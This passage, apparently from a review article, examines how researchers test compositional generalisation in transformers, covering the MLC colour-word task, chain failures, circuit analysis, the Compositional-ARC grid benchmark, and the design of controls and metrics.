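Both rules match a phrase that contains both words, so the one listed first determines how the phrase splits. If the "kiki" rule comes first, "dax kiki wif tufa lug" splits at "kiki" and means GREEN BLUE RED. If the "tufa" rule comes first, it splits at "tufa" and means GREEN RED BLUE. The study examples included phrases that show which rule comes first. The researchers also checked that every grammar allowed by the meta-grammar and consistent with the study examples gives the same answers to the test queries.

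Now take the chain "dax kiki wif tufa lug kiki zup", with the "kiki" rule first. When "kiki" occurs twice, the phrase splits at the second one:

1. Swapping the two sides gives ⟦zup⟧ ⟦dax kiki wif tufa lug⟧.
2. The second bracket splits at the remaining "kiki" and becomes ⟦wif tufa lug⟧ ⟦dax⟧.
3. "Tufa" keeps its two sides in order, so the full answer is YELLOW GREEN BLUE RED.

Willkomm and colleagues also tested the two parts of the chain as separate queries. The inner part is "dax kiki wif tufa lug", which means GREEN BLUE RED. For the outer part, they replaced the inner phrase with the colour words for its answer, giving "wif lug dax kiki zup", which has the same answer as the whole chain. The transformer got none of the full chains right, but it answered the inner query correctly in all 5,000 cases and the outer query in 98.8% of them.

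In 80.5% of cases, it reversed the whole list and gave YELLOW BLUE GREEN RED, which would be correct if "tufa" followed the same rule as "kiki". It failed in much the same way on the chain with "tufa", "kiki" and "tufa" when the "tufa" rule came first, scoring 100% on both parts but 2.6% on the whole.

The transformer was perfect on chains of the same length with three "kiki"s, so length does not explain the failures. Training on human-like errors does not explain them either, because the variant without that training got 0% of the first type of chain right and 2.0% of the second, although it was perfect on the shorter phrases with one "kiki" and one "tufa". It made different mistakes on the first type. In 54.0% of cases, it gave the answer that would be right if the "tufa" rule came first, so it grouped the long phrase by one rule order and the short phrases by the other.

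The perfect score on three "kiki"s doesn't necessarily show composition, because the answer is always the list of colours in reverse. A network can find it by reading the phrase backwards, without nesting one rule inside another. This shortcut doesn't work on chains that mix the two words. The transformer scored between 26.1% and 98.8% on the other mixed chains, so it doesn't fail on every chain of three.

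The outer query also makes the problem easier by supplying the result of the inner one. A solver that could write down GREEN BLUE RED and then apply the last "kiki" would get nearly every chain right with the skills this network already has. The network can't do this because it answers each query directly and has no access to its answers to other queries. The test therefore shows that the network cannot combine the steps in a single pass. A version that could record intermediate results might do much better, but Willkomm and colleagues did not test one.

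They argue that Lake and Baroni's condition doesn't excuse this failure, because the episodes, lengths and types of rule all fall within the training range. Their argument depends on what counts as familiar. By the meta-grammar's sampling proportions, fewer than one training language in a hundred should contain both rules, and only 8% of training queries have six or more words, so the network had probably seen very few chains like these. Still, a learner who had worked out both rules and their order would not need practice on each chain.

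### What happens inside a small network

*An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2025) also examines how a small transformer finds its answers. The network was trained in the same way as MLC, but on a simpler version of the task where each query applies one function word to single colour words. It answered 98% of new problems correctly, and the network in the journal version, *Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026), answered 94%.

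They concentrated on attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information from one word to another. Starting from the network's answer, they worked backwards to find the heads that contributed to it. At each step, they replaced the output of some heads with its average over many problems and measured how much of the correct behaviour remained. The heads they found carry out a procedure with three steps. Suppose one study example is "wif blicket dax" with the answer GREEN RED GREEN, and the query is "zup blicket lug":

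1. The network links each colour in the example's answer to the position of its word. GREEN belongs to the first word and RED to the third, so the pattern is first, third, first.
2. It links the colours of the words in the query to their positions. YELLOW belongs to the first word and BLUE to the third.
3. It follows the pattern with the new colours and produces YELLOW BLUE YELLOW.

The procedure works without a concept of "surrounding". To check whether the network had one, Tang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify each function from the network's internal activity. The classifiers did no better than chance, though they could have missed a more complicated code.

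To test whether the network uses these positions, Tang and colleagues swapped its position information for the two colour words. The head that selects the next colour shifted its attention from the correct colour to the other one, as it should if the network follows the procedure. Scrambling the positions at random did not cause this shift. The swap lowered overall accuracy from 94% to 76%, so many answers stayed correct, probably because other heads do the same job. Removing any single head had little effect.

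This procedure would explain much of the pattern in the previous tests. It works for any words and any arrangement of colours, because it treats positions separately from the words that fill them. But it depends on the function word being in second place. When Tang and colleagues moved the function word to the front, accuracy fell to chance. They found nearly the same set of heads in a second network with three layers and functions of up to five arguments.

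The explanation doesn't cover the chains, because each query in this task has only one function word. The network is also smaller than MLC's, so MLC may use additional procedures. Willkomm and colleagues do not count the study as evidence of the third kind, because it explains one operation rather than a whole grammar. They also warn that an intervention like the swap can have the expected effect even if researchers have misunderstood the mechanism.

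### By rule or by resemblance

Filling new words into the pattern of an example is a way of generalising by resemblance. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, designed a test that separates this from generalising by rule. Suppose a learner sees that a red square and a red circle are both called "dax", while a blue circle is called "wif", and must then name a blue square. Colour alone explains all three examples, so a learner who looks for the simplest rule will answer "wif". A learner who goes by resemblance has reason to give either answer, because the blue square shares its shape with a "dax" and its colour with the "wif".

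Small transformers always followed the rule when they had learned the examples during training, but chose the two names about equally often when the examples were in the input, as they are for MLC. Willkomm and colleagues cite this as support for their view that MLC puts new symbols into old patterns instead of inferring rules.

Chan and colleagues also found that the preference for resemblance can change. A language model with 70 billion weights partly followed the rule when the examples were in its input, while a model with one billion relied almost entirely on resemblance. Chan and colleagues then trained a small transformer on problems of this type whose correct answers required the rule, and it learned to follow the rule on new ones. MLC's training also rewards answers that follow rules, so the preference found in small transformers without such training can't settle whether MLC generalises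 by rule or by resemblance.

Willkomm and colleagues also appeal to the "coverage principle", which gives a precise account of how far a learner can get by substituting one fragment for another. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, develop it with a two-step task. The input is three symbols. A hidden table turns the first two into an intermediate symbol, and a second table combines this with the third symbol to give the answer:

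answer = *f*₂(*f*₁(*x*₁, *x*₂), *x*₃)

If the pairs AB and CD have the same intermediate symbol, ABE and CDE must have the same answer, and so must ABF and CDF. A learner that notices that the two pairs always lead to the same answer can treat them as interchangeable and infer the answer to CDG from the answer to ABG. The coverage of a set of training examples is every input that a learner can reach from them through such substitutions.

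Chang and colleagues found that transformers needed more than one shared context to treat two pairs as interchangeable, though in principle one could be enough, such as the E in ABE and CDE. They trained a transformer on 10,000 examples with 50 symbols. It learned inputs supported by many shared contexts quickly, and those supported by few much later. On inputs outside the coverage, its accuracy stayed at chance, about one in 50. Increasing the network's size from 68 million to 1.5 billion weights didn't noticeably change how fast the amount of data needed grew with the number of symbols.

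This resembles the result with the chains, where the network knew the parts but not the whole. But Chang and colleagues trained their networks on one fixed task, and filled the tables at random so that the networks could exploit little apart from substitution. MLC has to learn a new language from its input, and its languages have regular rules. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) similarly distinguishes handling new combinations of data in a fixed task from handling new tasks. Chang and colleagues also state that coverage limits only learners that rely on substitution, and that other ways of generalising exist. The principle therefore describes how MLC may be failing, but doesn't prove that it must fail.

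### Would broader training help?

All the structural tests of MLC used small networks trained on languages from a single meta-grammar. Willkomm and colleagues trained each of their networks only once, so the exact percentages might change with another run. The main failures are more certain, because the three networks released by Lake and Baroni share them. Willkomm and colleagues did not test any large language models, so their results don't show whether such models would fail on the same chains. They suspect that the variety of these models' training text could hide a similar weakness.

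They did not test people either, and acknowledge that human performance on the new rules and chains is unknown. Volunteers might also make mistakes on a seven-word chain, so a useful study would test whether people who answer both parts correctly usually answer the whole chain correctly too.

The network may also just need more varied practice, as Irie and Lake's proposal about incentives and practice would suggest. Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to follow rules, which is a modest reason for optimism, although their task was much simpler. Willkomm and colleagues are sceptical. Adding the failed chains to the training set would probably improve the scores on those chains, but they think it would teach the network one more structure, not how to work out new ones.

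An experiment could test this by training a network on many kinds of chain and then giving it kinds it had never practised. If the network solved those too, broader training would have removed the failure. Otherwise, the training would only have changed which kinds of chain the network fails on.

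## The same design with shapes instead of words

Nearly every test described so far uses words, real or invented, so it is hard to tell how much of the difficulty comes from the words. *Compositional-ARC*, by Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, keeps the design of the colour task but replaces the words with visual cues. The learner sees pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and has to produce the "after" grid for a new case. The grids imitate the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of visual puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019.

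### One episode

Each grid is ten cells by ten and contains an object, which is a connected patch of one colour, and sometimes a second object near it. The cues are the object's shape, its colour and the presence of a particular neighbour. Each cue signals one of five kinds of change. The object can move one cell right or down, rotate by 90 degrees, flip, grow by one cell to the left or upwards, or turn red or orange.

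The hidden grammar links cues to changes, and the links differ from episode to episode. In one episode that Mondorf and colleagues print, a certain shape signals a clockwise rotation, a certain colour signals a move to the right, and a certain neighbour signals growth to the left:

| Cues in the grid | Change | Role in the episode |
|---|---|---|
| shape | rotate | two study examples |
| colour | move right | two study examples |
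| neighbour | grow left | two study examples |
| shape and colour | rotate, move right | two study examples |
| shape and neighbour | rotate, grow left | two study examples |
| colour and neighbour | move right, grow left | two study examples |
| all three | rotate, grow left, move right | query |

Suppose the object in the query is a yellow vertical bar of two cells. With the neighbour left out of the drawing, the changes look like this:

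```
start          rotated        grown left     moved right
. . . Y . .    . . Y Y . .    . Y Y Y . .    . . Y Y Y .
. . . Y . .    . . . . . .    . . . . . .    . . . . . .
```

The rotation turns the bar around its top cell. For an exact match, all 100 cells of the answer have to be right.

### A control that shows the whole change

A model might fail this query because it can't combine the changes, or because it can't handle grids at all. To distinguish these causes, Mondorf and colleagues added a control condition with the same kind of query but different study examples. These examples are three grids that contain all three cues and already show all three changes, so the model has nothing to combine.

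They tested three general language models and two smaller ones that other researchers had trained on ARC puzzles. The larger of those two, with 8 billion weights, won the 2024 ARC Prize, a puzzle-solving competition. They also used MLC to train their own networks, one for each condition, with 5.7 million weights each.

| Model | Control | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.28% | 0.99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.08% | 2.66% |
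| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 64.04% | 0.53% |
| puzzle model, 3 billion weights | 85.85% | 0.87% |
| same, trained further on the study examples | not tested | 73.70% |
| puzzle model, 8 billion weights | 95.71% | 0.70% |
| same, trained further on the study examples | not tested | 78.20% |
| MLC network, 5.7 million weights | 99.92% | 78.26% |

GPT-4o failed most of the control problems too, so its score on composition is weak evidence of how well it composes. The results for o3-mini and the 8-billion-parameter model are more informative. Both usually produced the answer after seeing the whole change, but almost never did when they had to assemble the change from its parts.

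However, a model can solve the control by copying, without rotating or flipping anything. In any one episode, every object with all three cues has the same shape and colour, so the three control examples all show the query's object turning into the same final form. The model can copy that form and place it at the same distance from the starting position. A good control score therefore shows that a model can read and write grids, but not that it can carry out each change on a new object.

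A stricter control would test each change alone. *BDH-CQ* (2026), a study of a different network on similar grids, included such a test. For two kinds of operation, the network solved only one of 24 problems even when the operation appeared alone, so the difficulty of combining operations could not fully explain its failures when these were combined.

The errors in Compositional-ARC fill some of this gap. Before further training, 53% of the 8-billion-parameter model's errors matched the correct result of applying just one change, and another 29% matched the result of applying a pair. The model could evidently carry out many of the changes but left some out. For o3-mini, these two kinds of error made up 44% of the total, and about half of its errors were shapes that matched neither a single change nor a pair.

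Mondorf and colleagues also report that every model coloured the objects correctly at least 97% of the time. But neither combination of changes in this test includes a colour change, so a model only had to keep the colours it was given.

### Do the examples determine the answer?

The order of the changes can matter. If the yellow bar grows to the left before it rotates, it becomes a square of four cells and stays a square when it rotates. The paper doesn't state the order, and the prompt given to the language models says only that the changes happen "simultaneously".

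The paired examples mostly make the order of the changes clear. Moving an object or changing its colour gives the same result before or after any other change, so order matters only among rotating, flipping and growing. Each combination in the test contains exactly two of these three, and the study examples show those two together. A learner who sees a rotated and grown object can work out which change came first, unless the object is so symmetrical that both orders give the same result.

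Symmetry can also make one change look like another. A square of four cells that rotates around its top-left cell ends up one cell to the left, as if it had moved. The MLC network has an advantage here, because no object in its training data simply moved left. The language models' prompt does not list all the possible changes. It mentions rotation, movement and colour change as examples, but not flipping or growth.

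Mondorf and colleagues did not test people, so it is unknown how often a careful person would find the intended answer.

### Three rules or an extended pair

The MLC network was trained on episodes with other combinations of three changes. Five kinds of change give ten possible triples, and Mondorf and colleagues kept two out of training. In the main test, one held-out triple was moving, rotating and growing, and the other was moving, flipping and growing. They repeated the experiment with three other choices of held-out triples. The network averaged 86.73% over all four choices, and the 78.26% in the table is the lowest of the four scores. In a version with more directions and colours, a newly trained network scored 88.10% on the original two triples.

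The network had already seen every pair of changes in the new triples during training, because each pair belongs to three of the ten triples and only two triples were held out. The study examples then show the relevant pairs again. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* found that networks did worse as the pairs of operations in the test differed more from those in training, which suggests that this arrangement favours the network.

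A learner could even solve the printed episode without combining three rules. The examples with the shape and the neighbour already show the query's object after it has rotated and grown. The learner only has to copy that form, give it the query's colour and place it one cell further to the right.

Such a shortcut is possible whenever one of the three changes does not alter the object's form (as with moving and recolouring) and the study examples show the other two changes on an object of the right shape. The only triple without moving or recolouring is rotating, flipping and growing. This triple was in the training data for all four versions of the experiment, so the network was never tested on an unfamiliar triple in which every change alters the object's form.

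The researchers' ablations, in which they removed parts of the training or of the study examples, fit this explanation:

| Version of the MLC network | Accuracy, mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| complete | 86.73% (6.03) |
| without examples of single changes | 75.27% (12.95) |
| without practice in copying study examples | 69.05% (9.23) |
| without examples of pairs | 21.01% (19.07) |

A learner that builds its answers from three separate rules should depend heavily on the examples of single changes, but the network did fairly well without them and mostly failed without the pairs. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that composing three changes directly is harder than building on a pair. But removing the pairs also removes the evidence about order, so the network may have lacked information as well as skill. The large standard deviation means the drop in performance varied greatly with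 the choice of held-out triples.

The network can also succeed without learning which change each cue signals. Every query contains all three cues, so applying every change in the study examples gives the right answer. In the colour task, however, a learner who confuses the function words will make mistakes. A few queries with only one or two cues would show whether the network had learned what each cue signals.

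The 8-billion-weight model's 78.20% is in one respect better evidence of composition than the MLC network's almost identical score. The MLC network had practised on tens of thousands of episodes with triples, whereas the larger model's test-time training adjusted its weights on the test episodes' study examples, which contain only single changes and pairs. The problem supplies the answers to these examples, so training on them did not reveal the answers to the queries. However, the larger model had already trained on many ARC-style puzzles, some of which may have required similar combinations.

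In 72% of its remaining errors, the larger model applied two changes and left out the third. The MLC network did this in only 9% of its errors, and usually produced a wrong shape instead. It had presumably learned from practice that it had to apply all three changes, but couldn't always work out their combined result.

Willkomm and colleagues place such visual results among those that rest on accuracy in held-out episodes. A larger set of changes would allow a harder test. *COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2025) provides 28 changes that can be combined on similar grids. These make 3,276 possible triples, enough to keep selected pairs out of training as well.

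### Grids written as text

The language models received each grid as rows of numbers, with 0 for black and 1 to 9 for the colours. Vertically adjacent cells are ten numbers apart in this text. To identify the yellow bar, a model has to detect that a 3 in one row is directly above a 3 in the next. The composition problem contains 25 grids, or 2,500 numbers, while the control contains seven.

*When 2D Tasks Meet 1D Serialization* (2026) calls this mismatch "serialization friction". The text keeps every entry of the grid, but relations that were visible in the layout become implicit. The choice of text format also affects performance. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), a poor choice lowered it by about 10% compared with plain comma-separated rows, and some very compact formats did much worse.

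The MLC network received each grid as 25 blocks of four cells, each labelled with its row and column, so it did not have this difficulty. Its lead over the language models therefore reflects clearer input as well as its special training.

The text format can't explain the whole failure, since o3-mini solved 64% of the control problems in the same format. The longer input may have contributed to the drop in its score. Adding a picture of the grids didn't help. In the control, it lowered GPT-4o's score from 22.28% to 19.42% and Gemini's from 30.08% to 17.19%. The models still received the text, so these results don't show how they would have done with pictures alone.

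### Newer models

The general models in this comparison date from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and Mondorf and colleagues ran o3-mini at its low reasoning setting to save money. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports that on related puzzles, GPT-4o scored far below o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all of which reason before answering.

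Nobody appears to have published a newer model's score on Compositional-ARC. Scores on the puzzles that inspired it have since risen close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 list GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the original benchmark, and 95.8% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Claude Fable 5.2 and the best Gemini 4 model scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 94% on ARC-AGI-2. Current models can clearly infer complicated changes from grids. But the examples in an ARC puzzle usually show the complete rule, as in the control condition, so these scores don't directly measure the step from pairs to triples.

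Some systems now solve such puzzles by writing programs, much as Nye and colleagues' solver wrote grammars. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 with an open model whose agents write candidate programs and test them. On Compositional-ARC, testing programs on the study examples would rule out those that apply changes in the wrong order. It would not guarantee composition, because a program with a separate case for each of the six cue combinations in those examples would pass but could not answer the query.

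### What removing the words shows

Language models of early 2025 failed to combine changes to shapes, so the difficulty can arise even without pseudowords to learn or odd spellings to split into tokens. MLC also worked with shapes, while a similar network with ordinary training on one fixed visual grammar got none of its 20 test problems right. Practising on many changing grammars therefore helps outside language too.

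The task still has a vocabulary of sorts. The link between a certain shape and "rotate" is as arbitrary as the meaning of "fep", and the learner has to infer both from examples. A low score can still mean that a model never learned the cues, just as the models in DecompSR often failed to learn the direction words.

The cues also still specify what the learner should do. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) classify Compositional-ARC as a task whose input already specifies the actions in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* In their own task, a network receives a starting grid and a target grid and must find the moves that lead from one to the other. Their largest network solved 79.6% of ordinary held-out problems but only 55.3% of problems designed to make the moves interact. When the input supplied all the moves except the last, its score on the interacting problems rose to about the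 ordinary level.

Replacing words with shapes removes the word order and nesting found in phrases. A grid has at most three cues, and they have no order. Compositional-ARC therefore tests whether a learner can apply several changes to one object, but not whether it can work out how the parts of a long phrase fit together.

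## Which design choices make the task informative

In the colour task and its visual counterpart, a learner can sometimes reach the right answer by extending a study example. A designer can't block every such shortcut, but can choose queries, such as "zup kiki dax fep", on which the likely shortcuts lead to different answers. The gold grammar applies "kiki" last, so it puts the output of "dax fep" before that of "zup". The table compares this query with "zup kiki zup", which distinguishes far fewer ways of reaching an answer. A question mark stands for an arbitrary colour.

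| How the learner answers | zup kiki dax fep | zup kiki zup |
|---|---|---|
| gold grammar | RED RED RED YELLOW | YELLOW YELLOW |
| keeps the word order | YELLOW RED RED RED | YELLOW YELLOW |
| applies "fep" last | RED YELLOW RED YELLOW RED YELLOW | YELLOW YELLOW |
| copies the answer of a similar study example | GREEN GREEN GREEN BLUE | GREEN BLUE |
| translates word by word | YELLOW ? RED ? | YELLOW ? YELLOW |
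| fills in the pattern of "lug kiki wif fep" | RED RED RED YELLOW | YELLOW YELLOW |

A learner who never reverses anything would still get "zup kiki zup" right, because its two sides have the same colour. For "zup kiki dax fep", every wrong route in the table except the last gives a wrong answer. A learner who uses "lug kiki wif fep" as a template, replacing GREEN with RED and BLUE with YELLOW, would still get it right.

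Removing that study example would not help, because it is also the one that shows that "kiki" applies after "fep". The solution is to use a query whose pattern appears in none of the examples, such as "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep".

*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) makes the general point that a substitute for the rule may happen to give the same answers on the test set. A learner who always applied "fep" last would contradict a study example but still get seven of the ten published queries right.

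### Shortcuts and their controls

Each way a model could answer correctly without compositional skill needs its own control. The best protection against recall of a published grammar is a new grammar for each test. *RELIC* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models can recognise the strings of an invented language, generates its grammars at random. Four settings control the numbers of symbols and rules, so researchers can make harder problems that a model is extremely unlikely to have seen.

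| Wrong route | Control | Present in | Missing from |
|---|---|---|---|
| copying the nearest study example | queries that differ from every example by more than one word | nine of the ten published queries | the control condition of Compositional-ARC, which shows the finished object |
| translating word by word | function words that have no colour of their own | "fep", "blicket" and "kiki" | the query with six YELLOWs, which also has six words |
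| keeping the word order | a function that reverses, with different colours on its two sides | "zup kiki dax" | the three published queries without "kiki" |
| applying functions in the wrong order | an example that shows the order, and a query on which it matters | "wif kiki zup fep" | the seven published queries on which applying "fep" last does no harm |
| guessing by elimination | more colours to choose from than the language uses | the main experiment of Lake and colleagues | their two-colour problems, on purpose |
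| recalling a published grammar | new random grammars | *RELIC* | the test by Qiu and colleagues, which put new words to the published rules |
| reusing a rule pattern from training | rule forms kept out of training | the networks that Goodale and Mascarenhas trained without rules of length four | most of Lake and Baroni's 200 test languages |

Using new grammars does not remove the need for other controls. Every grammar in *RELIC* is new, but strings in a language and strings outside it have different length distributions, so a model might still improve its score by guessing from length.

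### Do the examples determine the rule?

Suppose a learner has seen "fep" only in "dax fep", which means RED RED RED, and "lug fep", which means BLUE BLUE BLUE. In both examples "fep" follows a single word, so they don't show whether it can also repeat a phrase. If the language joins plain words in order, as MLC's training languages do, "dax wif fep" can test this. It means RED GREEN GREEN GREEN if "fep" repeats only the word before it, and RED GREEN RED GREEN RED GREEN if it repeats everything before it.

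A program can find such gaps by listing the rival grammars. Here is the calculation for the gold examples:

1. Choose the set of possible rules. MLC's meta-grammar allows 1,990 forms of function rule, 14 with one argument and 1,976 with two.
2. Test these forms on the examples that contain a single function word. Two forms survive for "fep" (it repeats a word or a phrase three times). Four survive for "blicket" and four for "kiki", because each side may take a word or a phrase.
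3. Combine the survivors in every possible rule order, which gives 2 × 4 × 4 × 6 = 192 grammars. Run them on the four remaining examples, which combine function words. Only 24 grammars pass.
4. Compare the answers of these 24 grammars to each query. They agree on all ten.

Within this set of rules, the fourteen examples therefore determine the answers to the published queries but not the grammar. They would not determine the answer to "dax blicket wif fep", because no example contains both "blicket" and "fep". The gold grammar gives this phrase no meaning, while other grammars that fit the examples give RED GREEN GREEN GREEN RED, or RED GREEN RED repeated three times.

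Willkomm and colleagues ran a check of this kind on all 3,000 sets of study examples in their experiment with chains of function words. When the grammars that fit the study examples give different answers to a query, a designer can drop the query or add an example that rules out the alternatives. Adding examples lengthens the input, which can hurt the performance of a network trained on shorter inputs, so replacing an example is safer. Willkomm and colleagues kept every set at 14 examples and 72 symbols.

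Researchers can also accept every answer that follows from a grammar that fits the examples, then check whether each learner's answers are consistent with each other. Someone who answers "dax wif fep" with RED GREEN repeated three times should answer "lug zup fep" with BLUE YELLOW repeated three times. Lake and colleagues did something similar in their deliberately ambiguous problems.

No list of rival rules is complete. For example, "fep repeats every word except zup" also fits the examples, and only the answer to "zup fep" could rule it out. The task relies on learners to dismiss such exceptions, so researchers have to decide how much they can fairly expect of them. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) discusses a strict standard, proposed by Geiger and colleagues in 2019, under which a test is fair if training has shown each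 function with every kind of argument it takes in the test. "Zup fep" would pass, because "zup" is a colour word like "dax". A query in which "fep" repeats a phrase would fail unless an example had shown "fep" after a phrase.

Moisio and colleagues accept that a test that meets this standard is fair, but they don't think a fair test has to meet it. They consider it reasonable to expect a network to understand a sentence whose subject has a structure it has never met in that position, because people can. For the colour task, the strict standard has a practical advantage because it rules out a missing kind of example as the reason a learner fails.

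### Three levels of novelty

A test language can be new in its words, in its combination of rules or in the rules themselves. Researchers can count each kind of novelty by comparing the test with the training data:

| What is new | How to count it | Lake and Baroni's 200 test languages |
|---|---|---|
| the words | look up each pairing of word and meaning in the training data | new assignments of familiar words |
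| the combination of known rule forms | replace the words with placeholders, then look up the set of three rules | 21 languages |
| a rule form | look up each rule separately | 1 language |

The other 178 languages are new only in their words. The training set is also less varied than its size suggests. Willkomm and colleagues counted 1,322 rule forms and 23,197 combinations of them in its 100,000 grammars, and 84% of the grammars have the same three rule forms as at least one other.

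Counting rules can still overstate novelty, because two combinations that look different may do the same thing. If "tufa" doubles whatever comes before it and "gazzer" triples it, then "dax tufa gazzer" and "dax gazzer tufa" both mean six REDs. A network that has practised the first phrase with many words may need nothing new for the second. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* proposes to measure this overlap directly:

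overlap = test combinations that do the same as some training combination ÷ all test combinations

In experiments with functions that edit strings of letters, the accuracy of networks trained only on final answers rose from near zero with no overlap between training and test combinations to about 80% with full overlap. The result depends on how similar two combinations must be to count as the same, and a loose definition of "new" can make a near-total failure look like success. When two combinations counted as the same only if they agreed on at least 95% of inputs, the networks scored 84% on a test that supposedly had no overlap. When agreement on 1% of inputs was enough, they scored 4%.

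The same paper also measures whether functions appear in different places in training and test. For phrases with *k* functions, it compares the frequency of each function *f* at each position *j*:

*D* = (1/*k*) Σⱼ Σ_f P_test(*f* at *j*) · log [P_test(*f* at *j*) / P_train(*f* at *j*)]

*D* is zero if the frequencies match and grows as they diverge. Accuracy fell steadily as *D* increased, even in networks that wrote out their intermediate results. A similar measure for pairs shows whether two functions often appear next to each other in the test but rarely in training.

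Comparing scores across levels also requires controlling for how many different words and structures the training data contains. New structures usually seem harder for networks than new words, but Moisio and colleagues suspect that this is because the usual datasets contain many words and few structures. They used a COGS test in which phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training but as subjects in the test sentences. A transformer got none of the test sentences right. When they added phrases such as "a man painting the spaceship" to training as both subjects and objects, accuracy rose to 32.0%, though it varied widely between runs. When the added phrases appeared only as subjects, accuracy was 0.2%.

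One study concludes that its network has to see several kinds of phrase in the same roles before it treats them as one category. In the colour task, a learner sees three colour words combined with function words but may see only one kind of phrase as an argument of "kiki". That difference could explain a lower score on new phrases, so a fair comparison of words and structures would vary both equally.

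### Five tests for different abilities

Even a well-controlled query tests only some of what people mean by compositional skill. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) divided the concept into five parts and designed a test for each. They trained networks on tens of thousands of examples from an artificial language of string operations, in which "repeat A B C", for instance, means A B C A B C. The middle column of the table adapts each test to the colour task. The last column gives their transformer's scores on the original tests; it got 92% of ordinary test items right.

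| Test | Possible version in the colour task | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| systematicity | combine two function words that never occurred together | 72% |
| productivity | use a phrase longer than any seen before | 50% |
| substitutivity | add a second word for RED and exchange it for the first | 90% to 98% |
| localism | compare "zup kiki dax fep" with "zup kiki dax dax dax" | 54% |
| overgeneralisation | include an exception to "fep" and see whether the learner applies the rule anyway | 88% |

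The substitutivity and localism scores measure how often two answers agreed, whether or not they were correct. A high overgeneralisation score means that the network tended to apply the general rule even to exceptions, which Hupkes and colleagues take as a sign that it had learned the rule.

Overall accuracy can overstate a model's ability to recombine what it has learned. Hupkes and colleagues designed their whole language so that a high score should require recombining its parts. Yet accuracy fell from 92% overall to 72% on their systematicity test, which used just four pairs of functions that they had kept out of training.

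A test of localism checks whether a learner works out the parts of a phrase before the whole. "Dax fep" and "dax dax dax" have the same output, so a learner who works this way should give the same answer whichever one follows "zup kiki". The transformer's two answers agreed only about half the time, although it was usually right on ordinary items. Willkomm and colleagues used nearly the same method when they replaced the inner part of a chain with the colour words for that part's answer.

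### Reporting the results

An average can hide whether a learner is moderately good at everything or perfect on some queries and very poor on others. Goodale and Mascarenhas could tell these cases apart because they ran each phrase with many pairings of words and colours. A report should therefore cover many grammars and word assignments, and show the spread of the scores as well as the mean.

Queries from the same grammar tend to succeed or fail together, because they share rules and examples. Ten queries in each of 200 languages are therefore less informative than 2,000 independent queries. Willkomm and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole episodes when they calculate margins of error.

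The method of collecting answers also affects how networks compare. MLC's main variant and its algebraic-only variant scored 95.7% and 95.2% on the same 2,000 queries when each gave its most probable answer. When Willkomm and colleagues sampled the answers instead, the scores were 83.8% and 92.6%, a gap of nearly nine points.

Breaking scores down by query structure shows which rules are difficult only if the structures are comparable. With a fixed set of 14 examples, a language with more function words has fewer examples of each word. Willkomm and colleagues found that the median number of examples for the tested rule fell from seven in languages with one function word to four in languages with five. Even when at least two examples showed the rule, accuracy fell from 93% with two function words to 84% with five, so the number of examples did not fully explain the drop.

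Accuracy on the study examples shows whether a low score reflects difficulty with new combinations. When a function word left a single colour unchanged, the rebuilt transformer answered only 6% of new queries correctly, but it also copied only 38% of the study examples that used the word, so it often failed even when no generalisation was needed. Wrong answers can also show which parts of the task the network got right. In 96 of its 97 errors on the standard test, it used only colours that belonged in the answer, and in 32 of them only the order was wrong.

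If a query combines several steps, researchers should also ask for each step separately. The transformer's failure on long chains is informative because the model could answer both parts separately. The recurrent network also failed on the chains, but it answered both parts correctly in at most 17.1% of cases, so its failure isn't evidence that it finds combining them especially difficult.

### What tighter control costs

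These controls make the language less like a natural one. Hupkes and colleagues chose artificial data because results from natural text are hard to interpret. A network may fail because the text didn't require it to learn compositional rules, or succeed through memorization and rough heuristics. They matched the length and nesting of their phrases to a large collection of English sentences to keep some resemblance to ordinary language.

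Natural languages also have exceptions, and words whose meaning depends on the context. Hupkes and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in which two sentences are true in every possible situation, and so have the same meaning on some theories, but Peter believes only one of them. Replacing that sentence with the other after "Peter thinks that" turns a true statement into a false one. The localism test is clear in the colour task because the output of "dax fep" never depends on the rest of the phrase, but a learner who failed the test in English might still be interpreting the phrase correctly.

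Removing variety can also cause the failure that a test is supposed to detect. The original COGS training set has only three kinds of noun phrase, far fewer than ordinary English, and the experiment by Moisio and colleagues suggests that this is part of why COGS is difficult. A low score on a very sparse language may be a poor predictor of how the same learner would do with richer input.

Comparisons with people impose different limits. Long phrases rule out templates but also make people lose track, and a volunteer can't work through 200 languages. Researchers can give each person a different language and combine the results, but then they need many more people. If the true accuracy on a type of query is about 70%, estimating it to within five percentage points takes roughly 320 independent answers, which means 320 people if each answers one such query. The original experiment had 20 people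 for its hardest queries.
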